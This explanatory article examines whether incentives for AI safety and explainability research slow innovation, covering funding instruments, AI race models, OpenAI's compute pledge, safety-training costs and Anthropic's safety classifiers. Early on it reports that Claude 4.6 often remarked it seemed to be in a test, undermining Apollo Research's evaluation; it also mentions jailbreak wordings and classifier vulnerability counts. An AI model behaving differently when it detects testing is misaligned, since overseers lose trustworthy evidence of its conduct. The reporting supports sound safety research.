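# Can incentives for AI safety and explainability research be designed without slowing innovation?

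## What do safety incentives pay for, and what would count as slowing innovation?

Incentives for AI safety research are payments, privileges and legal duties that governments, foundations and companies use to get more people working to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The usual worry is that these incentives will slow innovation, which is hard to assess without knowing what the money pays for and what would count as slowing.

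### The research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines capability research as work that trains stronger models and safety research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm. Both run on the same chips, so computing power used for one is unavailable for the other.

Training a model on more data so that it can finish longer programming jobs is capability research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, limits safety research to technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". One of its priorities is testing models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, ran into this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model frequently remarked that it seemed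 to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its results therefore could not offer reliable evidence of how the model would behave otherwise.

Plenty of work counts as both safety work and innovation. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024), a policy brief from the German economic institute ZEW, suggests factual accuracy as a measure of safety, but customers also want accuracy and would pay for it without a subsidy. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a law professor's case for rewarding safety work, concedes that scores on many safety tests rise with general ability, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety.

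Interpretability is the part of safety research that studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares it to an MRI scan. Researchers have looked at how models internally process harmful requests, for example, to learn why some wordings get past a model's safeguards. Explainability is the ability to give people who use a system, or are affected by it, a reason they can understand. The standard example, also used by Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*, is a loan applicant rejected by an automated system who wants to know why, whether the decision was fair, and what would change it. A map of the model's internals doesn't help the applicant, while a clear letter about low income may satisfy them and still misdescribe what the model computed.

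People confuse interpretability and explainability partly because the literature has no agreed definitions. Zhong finds three positions: that interpretable models explain themselves, that explainable models are interpretable by default, and that the words mean the same thing. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of 15 participants treated the terms as interchangeable. Official definitions add to the confusion. The white paper *Transparent AI* (2025) ties interpretability to how a model functions internally and explainability to why it made a particular decision, which is the usage here. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, does the reverse, using explainability for the mechanism and interpretability for the meaning of the output. A funder who announces a competition for "explainable AI" could therefore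 receive tools for examining a model's internals from one team and letters explaining decisions to customers from another, and both would fit the call.

### Why anyone else should pay

The case for outside money rests mostly on two ideas from economics. The first is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the person acting therefore ignores. *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change*, by Arnesen and Glennerster, uses cement as an example. Suppose a new kind of cement causes half the emissions and costs slightly more. The buyer pays the whole difference but shares the benefit with everyone on the planet, so most buyers choose the dirty kind, and firms that foresee this never develop the clean one. Rehse and Valet see the same problem in AI, where a developer collects much of the value of a more capable model but bears only a fraction of the cost when it fails.

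A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people or firms who did not pay for it. Rivals copy a technique, hire its inventors, or learn from someone else's success that the approach is worth trying. Arbel's example is a lab that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability and cannot stop competitors from using it. The copying benefits the public but weakens the lab's incentive to fund the work.

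### The instruments

A grant pays researchers before they start, on the strength of a proposal. They keep the money whether or not the idea works.

A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever first meets the sponsor's published criteria. Rehse and Valet want the EU to offer a series of prizes, each for the first developer whose model reaches a safety milestone. The others can then compete for the next one.

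A purchase guarantee, or advance market commitment, binds a sponsor to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that does not exist yet if someone develops it to a minimum standard. Donors used one to commit $1.5 billion to a pneumococcal vaccine for children in poorer countries. The Federation of American Scientists lists such commitments among the ways to pay for interpretability research.

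A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of its spending on qualifying research. If the credit is refundable, a company that owes too little tax to use it gets cash instead.

Some rewards offer advantages or status instead of cash. Arbel proposes that companies with strong safety records get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data, and that perhaps three organisations a year receive a presidential medal.

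Penalties such as fines and liability make harm expensive for whoever causes it. Liability is the duty to compensate people whom a product injures, and Rehse and Valet call it a de facto tax on unsafe systems.

A mandate requires a company to do something, such as test a model before release or give a refused applicant a reason, and penalizes it for failing to. Voluntary promises are weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

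### Who loses when the research fails

Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for inputs, from pull funding, which pays for results. Arnesen and Glennerster count grants and research tax credits as push, and prizes and purchase guarantees as pull. Christopher Snyder, an economist at Dartmouth, describes the difference as paying for attempts versus success.

Push and pull incentives differ in who carries the risk. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a one in five chance of working. If a grant covers the full cost, the funder loses $10 million four times out of five and the researchers lose nothing. Under a prize, the company bears the loss, so it will enter only if the prize exceeds $50 million, and it will want more if it thinks rivals may get there first. A tax credit counts as push because it pays whether or not the research succeeds, but it covers only part of the cost,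 so the company and the treasury share any loss.

Pull funding has the advantage when companies know their own chances better than the funder does. Every grant applicant has reason to exaggerate, whereas a company that privately doubts its idea will stay out of a prize contest. But sometimes the funder wants even doubtful candidates to try. Arnesen and Glennerster give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where each day of delay did so much harm that even candidates unlikely to succeed were worth pursuing. A purchase guarantee large enough to attract their developers would have overpaid the companies most likely to succeed. Economists instead recommended that governments pay for factories before regulators had approved any vaccine. Anyone who thinks safety research is comparably urgent has the same reason to favour push funding.

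Either kind of incentive can pay for research that would have happened anyway. If a company already spends $50 million a year on safety, and a 20 percent credit on all its safety spending leads it to spend $55 million, the treasury pays $11 million for $5 million of additional research. If the company reached $55 million by relabelling existing engineers' work as safety research, the treasury gets no additional research. Arbel responds to this concern with the example of the US tax credit for research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar.

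### Five things "slowing innovation" can mean

Arbel writes that tax credits and purchasing preferences "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". Arbel also writes that the tax credit would work by influencing where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. If the director sends them to safety research, they are no longer improving capabilities. Whether that counts as slowing innovation depends on which of five definitions of "slowing" is used.

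| Sense of "slowing" | What to measure | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrival of more capable models | The date at which models reach a given level of ability | A cap on computing power for capability research |
| Less research spending | Total spending on AI research, safety work included | Penalties heavy enough to put off investors |
| Fewer new firms | How many start-ups enter and find funding | Paperwork that costs ten people as much as ten thousand |
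| Resources drawn away | The share of researchers and chips on capability work | A subsidy that pays only for safety work |
| Slower adoption | How many people and organisations use AI, and how soon | A duty to explain decisions that some lenders cannot meet |

A policy can do one of these and hardly affect the others. In Gan's model, a developer puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Suppose a rule halves the capability share to 25 percent and leaves the safety share alone. The diversion is large, but the developer owns as many chips as before, and customers now get 70 percent of them instead of 45. In the model, AI's progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed and 22.1 months under the rule.

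The delay is small for two reasons. Returns to computing power diminish: quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so halving it costs less than a third of the pace. And the stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower developer does its later work with more of them. For a capability share x, the month of arrival T solves

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The 18 months and the growth rates are scenario assumptions, so the 22.1 figure is not a forecast. The useful result is the gap between the size of the diversion and the size of the delay, and that gap would shrink if the number of chips grew more slowly.

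The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continued, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly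 all white-collar work by about four.

Adoption can rise even when other measures of innovation fall. Bengio and colleagues argue that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, already keep organisations from using them. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument, citing a 2021 warning from a US national security commission that leaders will not adopt systems that behave unpredictably. If they are right, safety research that takes engineers away from capability work could still put AI into use sooner. Both are expert opinion from people who want more of this research, so the claim needs evidence from actual buyers. The effect on new firms is also uncertain. Rehse and Valet hope that rewards for safety would bring more European companies into a market where the EU has very few serious contenders.

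### Whether slowing is a bad thing

All of this assumes that slowing innovation is bad. Many people close to the technology want frontier development to slow down, including the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that capabilities have begun to advance faster than the work of preventing harm, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the more general argument that faster development leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, so safety research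 is less advanced when the next level arrives.

This camp disagrees about how much slowing is enough. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, and thinks getting the risk very small will take many years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits.

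The strongest reason to regard delay as a loss is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and supposes that AI far beyond human ability could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building such AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest calculation, people now alive would live another 40 years on average without it. If it went well and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

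The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put the limit at one in three. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations, which extinction would prevent, for later work. Even counting only existing people, he finds that delay is often worthwhile if safety research reduces the danger over time. The best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

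Some people would therefore reject the goal of "without slowing innovation" outright. For Lifland, an incentive that doesn't change the pace of development omits the most important thing. Someone who accepts Bostrom's calculations would object to a delay early on but might welcome the same delay at the end. In his model, the best wait is short when safety research moves very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also short when it barely moves, because waiting gains little. The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a rate in between. Funding that raises the pace of safety research from very slow to moderate could therefore strengthen the case for delay, and further funding could weaken it again.

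## Would developers do enough safety research without incentives?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already do safety research that nobody pays them or requires them to do. The argument for outside incentives is that developers stop too early, because another dollar spent on safety may no longer pay off for the company even though it would still benefit other people.

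### Why a company might stop too early

One reason developers might do too little safety research without incentives is that a company whose model causes a disaster cannot lose more than it owns, while the damage to outsiders could be many times larger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an extreme case of this problem, in which two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. A catastrophe would ruin both of them, whoever caused it. A company that expects its rival to deploy soon therefore gains no protection by waiting, and it gives up the prize for deploying first. Its loss from a catastrophe would be the same whether it deployed or waited, so a worse catastrophe does not make either company wait longer. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the loser gets nothing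 and that the race is already under way. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and restraint can hold if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

Safety research also has spillovers, since rivals can copy published methods. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, promised to share the results broadly and described the safety of other companies' models as part of the team's work. But copying weakens the incentive for capability research too, so by itself it is a reason to subsidise AI research in general. It tilts companies away from safety only if safety findings spread more easily than capability findings. They probably do, since many researchers think publishing safety findings is the responsible thing to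 do.

Finally, safety work takes time, and companies can gain an advantage by deploying first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this advantage can lead companies to deploy too early, especially when their systems are technically alike. In the same model, companies can also wait too long, letting their rivals discover what goes wrong.

### What customers already pay for

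Many AI failures hurt the customer first. If a coding agent deletes a client's database, its maker will probably lose the client, so the maker has a reason to prevent such failures even without a subsidy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of whether insurers could police frontier AI, predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It adds that a race can in principle even cause companies to invest too much in safety research, if that research is more profitable than the alternatives.

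Developers also have commercial reasons to fund interpretability. Engineers who can see why a model misbehaves can fix it faster, and buyers who distrust unpredictable systems may pay for models whose behavior can be explained. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI intended to fund its own work on automated interpretability, which uses software to search a model's internals for problems.

The argument that developers would do enough safety research without incentives is good for failures that customers notice, but much weaker for harm to people who aren't customers. A bank buying a model to process loan applications has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. If that is right,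 much of a general subsidy for "AI safety" would go to reliability work that companies would do anyway.

### What developers spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the best public figure for 2026, but it covers only one week at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power.

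That is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. It may also understate the company's safety effort. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure how much safety work the company does.

These percentages represent large sums. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Six percent of that would overstate the safety budget, because part of it goes to serving customers. Grants to outsiders are much smaller. OpenAI gave The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, $7.5 million, less than Anthropic would spend on computing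 and infrastructure in two hours at that rate.

Other measures are even rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated from staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort companies' publications by title, which takes little work but can easily misclassify them. Its comparison of companies mixes research papers with posts on corporate websites, and a company that publishes its safety work but keeps its capability work secret will look more focused on safety than it is.

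Nobody knows what the right share is, so a low share does not prove that a company spends too little. The underinvestment argument depends on what an additional dollar spent on safety research would achieve, which none of these figures measure.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to controlling superintelligent AI. The main recipient was to be a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

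The promise was smaller than it sounded because the words "to date" limited it to 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of the AI race, it will have 16 times as much after two years, and 20 percent of the original amount will be 1.25 percent of the new total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, based on six people familiar with the team's work, that the team's allocation never came close to the 20 percent OpenAI had pledged. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. One of the six said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a small amount for three years and most of the total in the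 fourth. Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike's public account supports theirs. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied to Leike that the company needed to keep stepping up its safety work to match the stakes. They favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. A change of mind about which research is useful could explain some of the team's lost resources, but not why the company never defined what it had promised.

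Like the White House Accord, the pledge carried no penalty, so the managers who divided the chips each quarter could give them to another team without facing consequences themselves. Any subsidy that pays companies by their "safety share" will need to specify what total the share is measured against, over which period, and on which hardware, all of which OpenAI left open.

### More rivals, more resources

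In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the choice such managers face when several companies compete. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the arrival of AGI.

If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, AGI has negative expected value for the firms, yet they keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

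The model's result on resources matters most for subsidies. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk in a market below the critical size, because firms can increase both safety and speed, but it raises the risk in a market above that size. Cheap chips for AI companies could therefore make development faster and safer in a concentrated industry, but faster and riskier in a crowded one. The model does not show whether today's industry is above or below the critical size.

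Merging AI companies because of this result would be unwise. In Polborn's earlier solo model (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The two models differ on the effect of adding competitors, so that effect depends heavily on how the race works.

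### Gan's race, step by step

Gan assigns numbers to a race among three labs. These are scenario inputs, not estimates of any real lab's behaviour or the actual chance of catastrophe.

Each lab starts from the earlier full-speed scenario, with 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety, and with arrival after 18 months.

During those months the lab runs a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan writes it as

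hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the model's capability, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it grows with the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

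The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a lab moving at full speed. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which such a lab crosses in the last three months. Slowing down lets safety knowledge build up before that half, but it also prolongs exposure to the hazard at each level.

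The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win it by arriving earlier. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. A lab choosing its own pace has to consider this advantage, but someone choosing one pace for all three labs can ignore it, because one of them will win the prize whatever the pace.

Gan calculates how much of the total hazard one more month of delay must remove to be worth accepting. The threshold is 0.25 percent under a common rule that sets a single capability share to maximise the labs' combined payoff, and 8.3 percent for a racing lab. Of that 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from the ordinary cost of waiting for income, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 from the contest between labs.

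Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the risk is about 6 percent. The rule nearly halts capability research. Labs use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for it and rely on the growing stock of chips for the rest of their progress. If only one lab slows this much, its rivals reduce their share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

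Forcing every lab to do more safety research helps, but the labs respond by racing harder.

| Safety share imposed on every lab | Capability share racing labs choose | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If developers must devote 25 percent of their research to safety, the risk under racing falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. It would fall to 4.1 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Under racing, all of the remaining 75 percent goes to capability research, and Gan's arrival formula then gives a race of about 15.8 months, shorter than before. In this case, requiring safety research would speed up AI progress.

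Better safety methods have a similar side effect. If labs learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace. But racing labs would raise their capability share to 61 percent, which would leave the risk at 66 percent. Funding better methods would therefore still reduce the risk, but by 9 percentage points instead of 12.

The last row of the table also shows a weakness in Gan's model. The labs put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into capability, leaving nothing for customers. No company that depends on revenue could do that, but the labs can here because Gan leaves customer income out of what they are trying to maximise.

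The strength of the contest is partly an assumption too. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the contest's strength so that racing labs choose a 50 percent capability share. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it cannot show that real labs race because of the prize. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for less of the difference.

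### Five points of computing power

A small change makes the incentive easier to see. The following calculation is this reference's own, using Gan's formulas and scenario numbers. Suppose a lab moves five points of its computing power from capability to safety, so that capability falls from 50 to 45 percent and safety rises from 5 to 10. Its arrival date T solves

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.50/0.45) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 2.927,

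so T is about 18.6 months, a delay of some 18 days. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The new rate of learning, relative to the old, is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(0.10/0.05) ≈ 1.21.

The lab learns about safety 21 percent faster. If all three labs made the change, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 63 percent.

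A racing lab would accept this trade if capability research were the only source of computing power. But it can instead take the five points from serving customers, because the model does not count customer revenue. Its learning then speeds up by the same amount, and it still arrives at 18 months. If every lab did this, the risk would fall to about 65 percent. The lab would refuse to go further and cut capability research from 50 to 45 percent.

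If one lab takes that step while its two rivals stay at 50 percent, it arrives 18 days late, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to 32.3 percent. Together with the delay in income, this reduces its expected payoff by about 1.6 percent. The slower pace also makes the lab's own models less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its chance of surviving to collect anything rises by about 1.5 percent, slightly too little to make up for the loss.

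If all three labs cut together, none of them falls behind. Each loses about 0.15 percent from the delay, while the chance of survival rises by about 4.7 percent, a gain roughly 30 times the loss. The loss to a lab that makes the same cut alone is small because Gan set the strength of competition so that a lab at 50 percent safety is just content to stay there. The table shows that if every lab were at 10 percent safety, they would rather go up to 58.9 percent.

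Real customers pay, so taking computing power from them also has a cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines that choice for a single lab under a regulator. Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. Which loss is smaller depends on how much customers gain when the lab finishes. In the baseline scenario, moving customers' computing power to safety early on cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, within one point of the best tested rule that also slows capability research. A lab can therefore do more safety research without delaying more capable models, but under this approach customers get less use out of the existing ones.

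### A race between volunteers

These models assume that competitors calculate their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports how people played a race game. In each round, paired participants chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that chance reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

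Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was about as common at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent.

They then used regressions covering 338 participants in 172 pairs to look for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the two fullest regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant only when the regression also included the player's first move, and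 then barely (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Both patterns are exploratory and need to be tested in a new experiment.

The imitation fits the idea that a lab's caution depends on what its rivals do. But it cannot show how strongly companies respond to each other, because a volunteer choosing between two options has no investors, customers, regulators or safety staff who might resign. The game also did not test whether people neglect harm to outsiders. An Unsafe choice put only the player's own winnings at risk, whereas the case for paying AI companies to do safety research rests mainly on the harm they could do to others.

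## How much speed or performance does safety and explainability work cost?

Safety work can make the finished model reason or write worse, increase the computing power each use takes, or delay the release. An incentive has to compensate the developer for whichever of these happens, and the right payment depends on which it is. For example, a funder can pay once for research that removes a performance loss, whereas extra computing adds an expense to every query.

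### Performance lost in training

The oldest measurements concern training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind they liked. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with first studying whether this training weakens models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tried was to merge the weights of different versions of the model.

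Training a model on human preferences can make it much more useful, even when it lowers some test scores. In OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Preference training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. Scores on some standard tests fell, but OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing ordinary training text into the preference training.

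More recent measurements deal with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), a proposed training method, gives an exact definition of the loss. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

When Δ is negative, the safety cost is the size of the drop. A model that falls from 80 to 76 percent on a set of math problems has lost four points, and one that stays at 80 has lost nothing. The 2025 survey instead defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "inevitably" causes, but researchers are still trying to settle whether safety training always causes a loss.

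*Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored the safety but lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. The paper compared two sets of safety training examples. In SafeChain, the model reasons its way to a safe answer, while in DirectRefusal it refuses straight away. Training on DirectRefusal made the models safer than training on SafeChain did, but it also lowered their accuracy more.

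Huang and colleagues say this trade-off seems unavoidable, but their result applies to models trained first for reasoning and then for safety. Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning or using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects moderately difficult examples and rewards answers that a program can check. The survey reports that the remedies it covers still left a slight loss.

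Most of these experiments add safety training to another developer's finished open model. A frontier developer can combine safety and reasoning examples throughout training, so it may lose less performance. Outsiders cannot check this, because developers rarely publish the same model's scores with and without safety training. The evidence therefore supports funding better training methods more than compensating developers for a fixed loss of performance.

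### Computing power at each use

The best public record of a safeguard's running costs comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content, particularly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the main model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, this increase of about 19 refusals was not statistically significant.

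A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The table shows how much computation each design uses, with the older design set at 100. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
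| Separate checks on the question and the answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One check that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small check on everything, a stronger one if it raises a flag | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe on everything, a stronger check if it raises a flag | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The safeguard caught more attacks when it read the question and answer together, but it needed 50 percent more computation. The researchers then reduced the computation by sending only suspicious conversations, about 10 percent of the total, to the stronger classifier.

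The last design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of conversations to the stronger classifier.

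If the old safeguard added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, a new one that costs 3.5 percent as much would add about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1 percent. For a service that costs $1 billion a year to run, the cost of the safeguard would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

The cost fell about 43-fold from the most expensive design to the cheapest, but only part of that came from safety research. A newer underlying model and more efficient engineering cut the cost roughly threefold, and the probe then cut it eightfold. Anthropic says the probe technique builds on its interpretability research, so this is a measured case of interpretability work lowering the cost of safety.

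The refusal rate fell by only about a third in the four-way comparison, much less than the 87 percent drop Anthropic reports by comparing the new rate of 0.05 percent with the original 0.38 percent. The second-to-last design refused fewer queries than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists may be refused more often than the average rate.

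The gain in security is uncertain too. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. The evidence for the saving in computing power is much stronger, although it comes from one company measuring its own product against one kind of misuse.

A subsidy that reimbursed developers for a 23.7 percent overhead would have overpaid them by a wide margin within a year. Anthropic was paying for the chips, so it already had a reason to reduce the overhead. Outside funding is more likely to matter where a company would otherwise run no safeguard.

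### Must an accurate model be opaque?

Many people believe that insisting on explanations means accepting worse decisions, because the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow. The idea spread partly through a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, included in the call for proposals for its explainable AI programme. It has some logic, because a complex model can represent patterns that a simple one cannot.

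Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model interpretable if a person can directly understand how it works, which is a stricter standard than being able to examine parts of its internals. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments.

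She argues on theoretical grounds that many different models can often fit a dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She also objects to attaching a separate explanation to an opaque model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model computes.

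One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Florida. Anyone can check how those rules apply to a particular defendant, whereas the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret.

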